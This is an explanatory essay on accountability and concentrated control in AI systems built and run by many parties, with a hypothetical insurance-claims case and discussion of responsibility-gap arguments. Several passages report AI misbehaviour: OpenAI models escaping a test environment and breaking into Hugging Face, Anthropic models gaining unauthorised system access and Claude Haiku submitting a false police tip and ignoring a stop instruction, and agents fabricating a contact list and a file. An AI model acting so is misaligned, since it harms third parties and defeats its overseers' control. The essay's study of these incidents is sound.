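# Governing AI systems shared among many parties: accountability and preventing concentrated control

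## AI systems that are built and run by many parties

A distributed AI system is one in which more than one party builds, owns or runs the parts, or in which several AI agents interact. Many AI products that businesses use fit this description. One company designs the chips, another rents them out from a data centre, a third trains the model, a fourth writes software around it, and a fifth uses the result with its own customers. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 for such ties. Starting from 36 model developers, they found about 9,700 organisations. The two main concerns in governing these systems are who is accountable when something goes wrong and whether any one party gains power over the others that it could misuse.

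### Agents and multi-agent systems

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) together with software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research body Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes an agent as repeating three steps. It plans how to make progress on a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and observes the result. It "plans" in the sense that the model produces the kind of text a person would write when planning. Software called the harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new text, and it can hold an action until a person approves it. A program that answers one prompt and stops is not an agent in this sense.

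An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The principal sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the first goal autonomy and the second solution autonomy. For example, an insurer can tell an agent to clear a backlog of claims without saying which files to open or in what order. This freedom makes the agent useful but also makes its actions hard to predict.

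There is only a convention for how much freedom a program needs to count as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products. To be included, a product had to make at least three tool calls without help, choose its own tools, have permission to change things on a computer, and cope with loosely worded instructions. Nearly all 30 ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The team found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill in.

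A multi-agent system contains two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. They can do this through messages or shared files. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and file storage. In mid-2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. When it told a second agent to look up the list, the second agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for it for four days while people repeatedly told them there was no list.

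### The layers, from chips to deployment

The lowest layer is compute. Firms such as Nvidia and AMD design chips, TSMC manufactures them, and cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure rent out machines that contain them. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which the cloud provider hosts the environment where an agent runs, and other parties supply the model, the tools and the application's code. The cloud provider knows which customers are using its machines and how heavily, and it can switch the machines off, but it usually cannot tell whether an agent's decisions are good.

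The layer above compute is the model, made by developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) specifies what a company that hosts a model can record: the text that goes in and comes out on each call, the time, the session and the customer's account. The host does not see what the agent then does in the world, which tools the agent has, or how the customer's software changed the text beforehand. It can change the model for every agent that uses it, or suspend an account. If a company runs an openly released model on its own machines, no outside host keeps a log. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI Act, a developer can stop a model from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than each builder of agents could separately.

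The agent software layer turns a model into an agent. The people who build it write the standing instructions, connect the tools and build the loop. Some organisations do this themselves, while others buy from suppliers. Buying lets organisations use agents without technical staff, but they then depend on the supplier to be careful. Reed and colleagues observe that these suppliers are often smaller and less technically capable than the model's developer, even though they adapt the model to the settings where harm occurs.

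The deployment layer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, such as a bank or a hospital. It sets the goal, gives the agent access to its records and accounts, and decides which actions need a person's approval. It understands the use better than anyone, but it may not know about weaknesses that the developer found in testing. The AI Act calls this party the deployer, whereas Reed and colleagues call it the user and reserve "deployer" for the firm in the middle.

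Shared protocols and infrastructure connect agents to one another and to their tools. They include message formats, registries of agent identities, common logs and payment systems. For example, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides of a card purchase recognise that an agent made it rather than the cardholder. The operator of such a system sees what organisations send one another, but seldom why, and can reject a message or exclude a participant.

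One company may occupy several layers. Cen and colleagues give the example of a cloud provider that also trains models and distributes applications. They prefer the term "network" because the relationships between parties can be circular as well as linear. The person affected by an agent's action is outside this network and had no part in producing the action.

No single party has complete information about the system. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organisation that uses an agent may not know about risks introduced earlier. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential or not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when one supplier's technology is combined with another's. In an incident in July 2026, two companies each held part of the evidence. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for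 others. Hugging Face detected the attack, contained it and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its own test. As Chocron and colleagues recount, the source became clear only when the two investigations converged, because nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

### Three tiers of common governance

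Reid and colleagues sort systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share, because much depends on whose rules bind both agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It sets their goals and permissions, keeps the logs, can test the whole system before launch and can halt it. Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, has trialled such agents to detect a network outage and move critical applications to working hardware. Even with one organisation in full control, agents that each pass their own tests can still fail in combination. The organisation does not have to operate everything itself. If a vendor runs the agent, the vendor and customer can be treated as joint deployers of one agent.

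Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment and accept common rules. They may write the rules together, or a mediating party such as an online marketplace may impose them as a condition of entry. A flight from Sydney to Singapore is a comparable case. It involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and it is routine because both sides follow an international framework.

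At this step, a deploying organisation can no longer inspect or test the whole system by itself. It cannot see the design or settings of the other side's agent, and its logs stop at its own boundary. Once its agent has committed to a purchase or sent data across, the organisation cannot undo this without the other party's cooperation, a contractual dispute process or the law, all of which move at human speed. Even when both sides use a common form, a field such as "deadline" or "authorised" may mean different things to the sender and the receiver. The organisation can still fall back on contract terms, agreed message formats and a route for disputes.

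No authority governs the agents that meet in open environments, and the organisation loses those supports too. It may not know whose agent it is dealing with, or even whether the other party is software. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found over 1.5 million agents but could confirm only around 17,000 human principals. If agents begin to copy themselves or pass on malicious instructions, nobody has the authority to order them all to stop. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every unknown agent as a possible adversary. An organisation can restrict its own agent so that it can do little damage, or join voluntary identity and reputation schemes, most of which are still immature.

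The paper argues that an organisation enters a tier through its own decisions about deployment, but its warning about customers suggests that this is only partly true. A company may build a service agent for human callers and keep every part of it in house. If a customer then uses an agent to make the call, the system includes an agent that the company does not govern, and the company may not notice.

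Reid and colleagues have no counts of how common each tier is in mid-2026, so they rely on conversations with people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups. They found two dominant uses. One is the internal assistant for coding, research or scheduling, where staff or automatic tests can check the output. The other is the narrow customer-facing agent, which extracts facts from documents or answers queries from a fixed handbook. Both fall under singular governance as long as the customer is a person. Even under singular governance, systems of agents designed to coordinate were rare. Companies had many agents but did not connect them, except in coding products where one agent hands sub-tasks to others.

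When an organisation's AI agent deals with another organisation, it usually still deals with a person. Agents from the company Pactum negotiate for Walmart with suppliers' human staff, and HappyRobot's agents book freight for firms such as DHL, mostly with human carriers. Some federated systems already have software on both sides, such as open-source projects to which many contributors' coding agents submit work, and automatic pricing systems that respond to each other on Amazon's marketplace. In industry, open deployments exist only on a small scale. Consumers face fewer obstacles because no risk department has to approve the agents they use. One such agent is OpenClaw, an open-source program from January 2026 that can check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems on the open web.

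The paper acknowledges ten people for this consultation and describes the result as a snapshot. The consultation is fair evidence of what firms like theirs were doing, but weaker evidence about the market as a whole.

### An insurance example

In a hypothetical case, an insurer uses a claims agent from a software vendor. A hospital's agent submits claims, the insurer's agent approves or refuses each one, and a payment firm's agent pays the approved claims. The insurer's and hospital's agents use the same developer's model and run on the same cloud. The insurer, the hospital and the payment firm have agreed on common rules, so the system falls under federated governance.

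Over one weekend the system refuses 400 valid claims worth $1 million in total, although every agent follows its own rules. The hospital's and insurer's agents interpret a field labelled "authorised on" differently. The hospital's agent enters the date on which a doctor signed off the finished treatment. The insurer's agent reads it as the date of the insurer's own approval, which must come before treatment, and refuses the claim because the date is too late. The hospital's agent has instructions to dispute a refusal only if the stated reason conflicts with the file. The date in the file fits the reason, so it disputes none of the refusals. The payment firm's agent pays only approved claims, and none of the 400 reaches it.

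The insurer Allianz already uses an agent, Nemo, to assess and resolve simple claims. If a hospital's agent runs on the same model as the insurer's, it is a weaker check on the insurer than it might appear, even though the hospital is a separate organisation, because the two agents can make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

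On Saturday, nobody has an obvious reason for alarm. The model's developer has logs of calls from two accounts but nothing that links them to the same claims. The cloud provider's machines run normally, and the vendor's software works as designed. The insurer sees refusals with plausible reasons, the hospital sees claims that its agent filed as instructed, and the payment firm sees little activity. When staff find the error on Monday, no single step stands out as the cause. Writers on responsibility call this difficulty the problem of many hands.

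### Two design questions

Such a system raises two design questions. The first is who is responsible for what at each layer, including who must explain the 400 refusals, who must correct them and who must pay for the loss. The second is how to keep any one party from gaining control that it could misuse. Either the cloud provider or the model's developer could stop the insurer's agent and the hospital's agent at the same time, whether by mistake, under pressure or for its own advantage. Cen and colleagues trace both problems to the same structure, in which resources and control are concentrated among a few suppliers while use and risk are spread across many customers.

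Making a shared system accountable can conflict with preventing any one party from controlling it. If the parties ask the cloud provider to keep a full record of all three agents and to halt them when something looks wrong, Monday's investigation becomes much easier, and the provider is clearly responsible for a late halt. But the provider can then read the other three parties' dealings and suspend their business, and anyone who wants to challenge its conduct has to rely on the record it keeps. If the insurer, the hospital and the payment firm instead each keep their own part of the record, and all three must agree before anyone changes a rule or halts an agent, none of them can take over the system alone. But a halt on Saturday then has to wait for all three, and if it comes too late, each can blame the other two. Decentralised AI takes this second arrangement furthest. No single operator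 runs the system, so there is no operator to abuse control, but there may also be nobody who can correct the 400 claims.

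## What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the common use of "accountable" as general praise for organisations that seem open, fair and well run. Bovens, who was studying the European Union, argued that nobody can reliably establish whether an organisation is accountable in that broader sense, because people disagree about the standards.

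### The elements of the definition

The actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a manager, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist, and it need not be the actor's principal. This matters in distributed AI systems because the people an agent harms are often not the people it acts for. In the insurance example, the insurer's agent acts for the insurer, but the hospital bears the loss.

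An AI agent is poorly suited to be the accountable actor. It can generate an explanation on request, but it has no money to pay a fine and no licence to lose, so a person or an organisation has to answer for its actions.

Suppose an insurance regulator asks the insurer to account for the 400 refused claims. The table removes one element of the definition at a time.

| Missing element | What happens without it |
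|---|---|
| An actor | The regulator asks who refused the claims. The insurer points to its software vendor, and the vendor points to the hospital. |
| A forum | The insurer publishes an explanation on its website, but nobody has the task of examining it. |
| A duty to explain | The insurer explains itself because a newspaper has the story. Next time it can stay silent. |
| Power to question | The insurer reports that its software worked as designed. The regulator cannot ask how each agent read "authorised on". |
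| Power to judge | The regulator hears the evidence and closes the file. The hospital still does not know which date to enter. |
| Possible consequences | The regulator finds the insurer at fault, and the insurer loses nothing by ignoring the finding. |

Scholars disagree about the last row, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of facing them distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Consequences need not follow in a given case, and a body other than the forum may impose them. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, yet they often secure redress. Bovens therefore prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", and counts vetoes, rewards and bad publicity along with fines.

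If any bad publicity counts as a consequence, nearly every company will count as accountable, because almost every company cares a little about its reputation. Bad publicity is also a weak consequence for a supplier that its customers cannot easily replace.

Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. If the insurer invites hospitals to comment on its claims rules before launch, the hospitals take part in the decision, but nobody has yet answered for it. Expecting to be questioned can still change behaviour in advance. An insurer that expects the regulator to review its refusals every month has a reason to test the date field beforehand.

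### Attribution, moral responsibility, liability and transparency

Attribution means establishing which agent or party caused an outcome. On Monday, an engineer at the software vendor might trace all 400 refusals to the date field within an hour. If the vendor then does nothing with the finding, no one has answered for the refusals, even though their cause is known. A forum can also act before anyone knows the cause. The regulator can require an explanation from the insurer on Monday morning, and that demand may prompt the engineer to investigate.

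Moral responsibility concerns who deserves praise or blame. An engineer who noticed the ambiguous field months ago and kept quiet deserves some blame, even if nobody ever asks about it. Conversely, a minister may be personally blameless and still have to answer to parliament for the mistakes of civil servants they have never met.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate. Suppose a contract obliges the insurer to pay the hospital $50 for every late payment, whoever is at fault. For 400 late payments in one weekend, the insurer owes $20,000. If repairing the date field would cost $200,000, the repair saves money only after ten such weekends, so the insurer may pay and change nothing. The hospital then receives compensation, which is a consequence in Bovens's sense, but not an explanation or a judgement on the system. It can get both from a lawsuit that reaches a hearing, but usually gets neither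 from a quiet settlement.

Bovens regards transparency as a precondition of accountability that is not enough by itself. Suppose the insurer, the hospital and the payment firm record every step in a shared log. The hospital's staff can see the refusals arrive on Saturday, each with its reason, but they can only watch unless a contract or law entitles them to an answer or lets them stop the refusals.

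A log may also go unread. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what Anthropic's models did in tests. The scan found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, staff noticed a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. The set contained a fourth case, which had been on record since January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

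Control also differs from accountability, since the cloud provider can switch off the insurer's agent without hearing any explanation from the insurer. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control, alongside orders, laws and financial incentives.

### Blame for the person nearest the failure

An arrangement can meet every part of Bovens's definition and still hold the wrong party to account. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called one such pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's analogy, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure that the operator could do little to prevent, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open. Its lamp in the control room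 went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve moved, so the operators concluded that it had closed. They later received much of the blame for the accident.

Nominal human approval can create a moral crumple zone, on purpose or by accident. Suppose the insurer hires a clerk who must approve every refusal. The clerk has two eight-hour shifts to review 400 files, or 2.4 minutes for each. In every file the date fits the reason for refusal, and the clerk's screen does not show what the hospital meant by the date. The clerk approves all 400. The insurer questions the clerk, finds that the approvals were wrong and dismisses him or her. The case has an actor, a forum, an explanation, a judgement and a consequence. But the date field is unchanged, and a more careful clerk would have made the same mistake.

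Bovens distinguishes whether accountability exists from whether an arrangement is good, and the clerk's case shows why the second question is necessary. A person's approval means little unless that person has time to examine the case, information that could reveal an error, and authority to refuse without being punished, so more time alone would not have helped this clerk.

*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes the same problem in public administration and calls it the "oversight fallacy". A human reviewer sees only the system's outputs, but the choices that matter came earlier, when someone decided what the system should optimise and which data it should use. Santoro imagines a city whose software sends more police patrols to areas with more recorded incidents. The patrols then record more incidents there, and the software sends still more patrols.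 A reviewer who looks for malfunctions will find none, because the system is working as designed.

Santoro's remedy is to set limits before a system starts work, such as what it may optimise and when it must hand a decision to a person. By Bovens's definition, these limits are control rather than accountability. They contribute to accountability if the officials who chose the objectives must later defend that choice before a council or a court. Santoro bases the argument on how such systems are built and gives no figures on how often reviewers lack the information to refuse.

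*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that companies remain formally accountable for their AI systems while practical control moves to vendors and cloud providers. Companies respond to regulation by adding ethics committees and oversight roles, some of which have no veto power. Frimpong offers this as a theory for others to test.

An insurer is only partly like the clerk, because it chooses its vendor. It can negotiate for test results, notice of updates and the right to suspend the software. A regulator can fairly question the insurer about those choices, even if it could never have inspected the model itself.

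### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. One page was about the murder and had a tip form, where the model wrote that the sender recalled someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the page described no suspect. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

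This case should have been easy to attribute, because one company made the model, wrote its instructions, ran the test and kept the transcript. Yet Anthropic discovered the tip only on 28 September, 72 days later. It had begun reviewing transcripts in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The police had the tip but did not know that a machine had sent it.

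Anthropic told the police on 7 October and met with them the next day, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). On 9 October the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), an account of this and other cases. It also briefed the White House and notified the other government agencies whose websites its models had misused.

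The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Most of the delay was in detection. Anthropic learned of the tip 72 days after it was made and notified the police nine days later. A strict deadline for reporting known incidents could have shortened the delay by nine days at most. Reducing the rest depended on somebody examining the transcripts sooner.

According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic said the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic concluded from its own records of the incident that the model was producing example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, though it said that further analysis might change this view.

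Some headlines called the model "rogue", which puts the blame on the component nearest the failure rather than on the people who wrote the instructions and connected the test to live websites. But better instructions might not have been enough. In another test, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission of a form, and it still submitted several because it acted on the assumption that another confirmation page would follow.

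Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". The police replied that their own safeguards had limited the effect of the tip, and that it was still just as serious for an AI system to present invented information as a witness's account.

Anthropic itself chose the most immediate consequences. It ended the test, added a validation step for future tests and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A criminal case looks doubtful. Pennsylvania's law against knowingly giving the police a false report applies to "a person", as The Standard noted in *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents*. The model is not a legal person, and Anthropic's staff learned of the tip only weeks later.

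The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was the forum with the strongest powers. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it asked Anthropic's executives to testify (UA.News, *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives*). The FTC had opened its investigation in the summer, before Anthropic disclosed the tip, so the tip alone did not cause it. None of these reports mentions a fine or a payment to the city.

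By Bovens's definition, Anthropic became accountable for the tip on 7 October, though only weakly. It explained itself, the police could question and criticise it, and a federal agency could demand documents. Before then, the police could not ask about the event because they did not know it had happened. They learned of it because Anthropic searched its own records and reported what it found. An FTC spokesman said on 9 October that disclosure of such incidents was "not optional", but The Standard's report of the remark mentions no law requiring it.

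### A test for any layer

These questions can be put to the operator of any layer, from the cloud provider to the organisation that deploys an agent.

1. Which person or organisation must answer for this layer, and did it have the time, information and authority to act differently?
2. Who can demand an explanation, and how would they learn of a problem if the operator kept quiet?
3. Can they check the explanation against records that the operator did not select?
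4. Can they, or a body they can turn to, impose a consequence that the operator would take trouble to avoid?
5. If the judgement goes against the operator, who must correct the system, and who checks that it happens?

The insurer's software vendor does badly on this test. It is a suitable actor to hold accountable, because it wrote the rule that misreads the date and could have tried it on a hospital's real files before launch. The insurer can demand an explanation under its contract, but the hospital has no contract with the vendor and must go through the insurer. Both the insurer and the hospital depend on the vendor's records of how the software reads the date field. The insurer can threaten to cancel the contract, but the vendor has little to fear if replacing its software would take the insurer a year.

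## Harms produced by many hands

A regulator that asks who must answer for a layer assumes that somebody was responsible for what happened there. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in different ways, it can be difficult even in principle to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands.

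Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Programmers, engineers, managers and machine operators all had some part in how it worked. Nissenbaum listed three further barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of programs while disclaiming liability for them.

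### The argument that nobody is responsible

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A party is morally responsible for a harm only if it contributed to the harm, could have foreseen it, and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A system that many parties run together can cause a harm for which no single party met all three conditions.
3. Nothing else, such as the software or the group as a whole, can bear the responsibility.
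4. Therefore such a system can cause a harm for which nobody is responsible.

The claim about foresight and control is more plausible for machines that learn. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that a learning machine can change its behaviour after it leaves the factory in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict, so neither has the control that would justify blame. This responsibility gap can arise with one company and one machine. When several companies combine their agents, each company also lacks knowledge of what the others have built.

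The table applies the three conditions to the 400 valid claims that the insurer's agent refused.

| Party | Contribution | Foresight | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its agent entered the date of the finished treatment | Only if it had asked how the insurer reads the field | Could have insisted on a definition |
| Insurer | Its agent refused the claims | Only if it had tested the agent on real hospital files | Could have suspended the agent |
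| Software vendor | Wrote the rule that misreads the date | Only if it had run the same test | Could have changed the rule |
| Model developer | Supplied the model | None | Could have suspended both accounts |
| Cloud provider | Supplied the machines | None | Could have switched the machines off |
| Payment firm | None, since it paid every claim it received as approved | None | None over the refusals |

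The argument seems to hold for Saturday, when nobody had a reason for alarm. It is much weaker for the months before launch, when the vendor, the insurer or the hospital could have found the problem by running an ordinary test or asking a question.

### Replies to the argument

Thompson argued that an official can remain personally responsible for a contribution even when many others contributed too. He rejected the habit of blaming either whoever is at the top of an organisation or the organisation as a whole.

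A related reply is that parties are responsible for how they set the system up. A driver who falls asleep cannot control the car at the moment of the crash, but is to blame for driving while exhausted. Similarly, the vendor could not foresee Saturday's refusals because it had skipped a test in the spring. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs, which found that poor coordination and poor system design did as much harm as errors by individual models. This finding gives the reply some support, because people chose those designs and could usually have tested them.

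This reply may still leave part of the harm unexplained. Skipping a test is a small lapse, but the refusals came to $1 million. If the vendor, the insurer and the hospital were each slightly careless, their shares of blame may seem too small for the loss. Some failures also result from combinations that no reasonable test would have included.

Peter Königs denies that such gaps are a serious problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that those who worry about them have not made clear when they arise or why they would be bad. The hospital, for example, can receive compensation even if nobody deserves blame. But compensation alone would not close any of the four gaps that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021): gaps in blame, in the ability to explain one's conduct, in public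 accountability and in the duty to prevent future harm.

Trystan Goetze proposes in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that people who build a system should take responsibility for its harms even when they are not at fault, because their work connects them to it. A parent may similarly apologise and pay for a window that their child has broken. The proposal gives the hospital someone to turn to, but does not settle which of several builders should take responsibility.

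### Decisions that most members would reject

The remaining premise is that a group cannot bear responsibility. A voting problem called the discursive dilemma shows why some philosophers reject it.

Suppose the insurer, the hospital and the payment firm voted before launch and agreed that agents could refuse claims without a person's approval only if refusals would be accurate and staff could quickly correct any mistakes.

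| | Will refusals be accurate? | Can staff correct mistakes quickly? | Should the group allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital | No | Yes | No |
| Payment firm | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on each condition and applies its rule, it allows automatic refusals, because each condition wins by two votes to one. Yet two of the three members would reject that result on their own reasoning. If the group votes on the final question instead, it does not allow automatic refusals, even though each condition has majority support. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that any method of combining judgements that meets a few mild requirements, not just majority voting, can produce inconsistent results.

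When the system later refuses valid claims, the hospital can point out that it never thought refusals would be accurate, and the payment firm can point out that it never thought staff could correct them. Pettit would hold the group itself responsible, since its decision does not match the view of most members. This makes sense for a company, which has money, officers and a way to change its rules. The three organisations in the example share rules but have no common fund or officer, so a regulator could not obtain an explanation or a payment from the group. The members still bear some responsibility, because all three accepted the voting procedure.

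### Agents that comply separately and discriminate together

A 2026 paper from researchers at the bank Santander describes a harm that can occur although every component passes its own check. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, consider two groups of loan applicants who are equally creditworthy. One group has "thin files", meaning short credit records, so lenders' estimates for its members are less certain. Each agent calculates a cautious score:

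score = estimated creditworthiness − caution × uncertainty + random error

The agent approves every applicant whose score reaches a threshold. Its local check tests only whether two applicants with the same score and circumstances get the same decision, and the agent passes every time.

With a caution setting of 0.3 and uncertainties of 0.30 and 0.65, the deductions are 0.09 and 0.195. If two applicants both have an estimate of 0.60 and there is no random error, the one with a long record scores 0.51 and the one with a thin file scores 0.405. An agent with a threshold of 0.45 approves the first and refuses the second, even though they are equally likely to repay.

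The paper also simulates 200 such agents over 400 steps. All of them receive the same signal about loan losses and become more cautious in response. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grows from 0.05 to 0.41 without any violation of the local check. When a monitor tracks the gap across all agents, restricts the most extreme tenth and corrects the rest, the gap stays at about 0.052, close to the chosen limit of 0.05.

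These agents are short formulas rather than language models, and the researchers wrote the rule that makes them more cautious. The monitor also receives the true difference immediately and without error. The paper presents the simulation as an illustration of a mechanism, not an estimate of what happens in banks.

In the basic example, even one agent using this formula would treat the two groups unequally. The example mainly shows that a consistency check cannot detect unequal results. The simulation adds a common signal that pushes all 200 agents in the same direction, so the disparity grows while every separate check continues to pass.

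The example is also weak evidence for a responsibility gap, because the bank chose the caution setting and the local check and could have compared approval rates across groups. Fair-lending law can judge a lender by its pattern of outcomes, regardless of which component caused it. Responsibility would be less clear if the 200 agents belonged to 200 different lenders, since each lender would see only its own part of the pattern.

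A bank also cannot easily prove in advance that its system has no gaps in responsibility. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite a mathematical result by Junli Jiang and Pavel Naumov (2025) about decisions that several agents make in sequence. Checking that every possible outcome has an individual agent responsible for it belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are extremely hard in the worst case. The bank researchers therefore recommend making named people responsible for each kind of collective outcome before anything goes wrong.

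### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the philosophical argument into mathematics. Their theorem, from April 2026, concerns groups of people and AI agents that influence one another. It imposes four conditions, or axioms, on any division of responsibility for an outcome:

- **Attributability:** a party can receive a share only if its action had a causal effect on the outcome.
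- **Foreseeability:** its share cannot exceed the probability of the outcome, given what it did and what it knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party must receive a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem also needs a measure of autonomy, which is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the probability that the agent does something its human supervisor would not approve of. The second is the fraction of the uncertainty about the agent's beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs are known. An agent that scores 0.8 on the first and 0.75 on the second has an autonomy of 0.6.

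Finally, the group must contain a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. In the paper's medical example, a diagnostic model informs an agent that recommends treatment, a doctor reviews the recommendation, and the doctor's updates go back to the diagnostic model. |C_min| is the number of members in the smallest such loop, which is three in this example.

The proof takes an outcome that depends only on the interaction within the loop. If the least autonomous AI agent in the loop has autonomy A, no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − A, because every member's prediction depends on an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden from it. The foreseeability axiom then limits each member's share to 1 − A, and the shares of all members together to |C_min| × (1 − A). Parties outside the loop had no effect on the outcome, so they receive nothing. The shares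 can add up to 1 only if |C_min| × (1 − A) is at least 1. This is impossible when

A > 1 − 1/|C_min|

The autonomy threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two members, about 0.667 for three, and 0.9 for ten. In a loop of three with an autonomy of 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility falls on no one.

The theorem does not address the reply that parties are responsible for how they set up the system, because its model takes the design as fixed and covers only the effects of actions within the system. A vendor that designed the loop but does not take part in it therefore has no effect on the outcome by definition. In the insurance example, this would exclude the party best placed to prevent the harm.

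Other assumptions narrow the result further. Each AI agent's behaviour must be close to a mixture of what a person would want and what the agent does based on private information, although the paper also gives a version with a weaker condition. Feedback must die down and settle into one stable state, which excludes runaway interactions. The pattern of who influences whom must stay the same during the period studied.

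The theorem applies only to frameworks that divide responsibility into individual shares. It does not apply if a group itself can be responsible, or under joint liability, where a court can make each of several defendants pay for the whole harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility result no longer holds if the attributability axiom requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

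In another respect, the theorem is too permissive. It allows shares of responsibility to go to AI agents as well as people, although only people and organisations can answer for a harm. In the medical example, the less autonomous agent in the loop has an autonomy of 0.175, far below the threshold, so the paper classes the system as one in which accountability is possible. But the doctor, the only person in the loop, can bear at most 0.825 of the responsibility, and the rest must go to software. If only people can bear responsibility, a loop with one person has a gap whenever A is above zero.

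It is also doubtful that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold or where there is no loop, as the paper claims. The claims system has no loop over the weekend, because the claims pass in one direction and nobody's reaction changes the next decision. If the hospital, the insurer and the vendor could each foresee the refusals with a probability of only 0.1, their shares could not exceed 0.3 in total, and the axioms would fail without any loop. The paper avoids this result by assuming that the contributing parties' foresight always adds up to at least 1.

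To test the theorem, the researchers generated 3,000 artificial groups with random autonomy scores and random connections. Every group above the threshold had unassigned responsibility, and no group below it did. This outcome was certain because the program calculated the unassigned part as 1 − |C_min| × (1 − A), which is positive exactly when A is above the threshold. The test could reveal a programming error, but it provides no information about real systems, and the paper states that it checks only internal consistency.

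None of the three main worked examples crosses the threshold. The medical system scores 0.175 and a financial trading system scores 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.667. The trading system crosses it only after the researchers raise its agents' autonomy. A government office has no loop, because officials review what the AI systems produce and send nothing back. All the scores are invented, so whether any system in use lies above the threshold remains unknown.

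### How well people and models find the cause

The theorem assumes complete knowledge of causes, which investigators rarely have. Researchers have tested how well language models can find the cause of a failure from a log, usually starting with Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed multi-agent runs. For each run, human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, the earliest mistake that led to the failure. The model must identify both. The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

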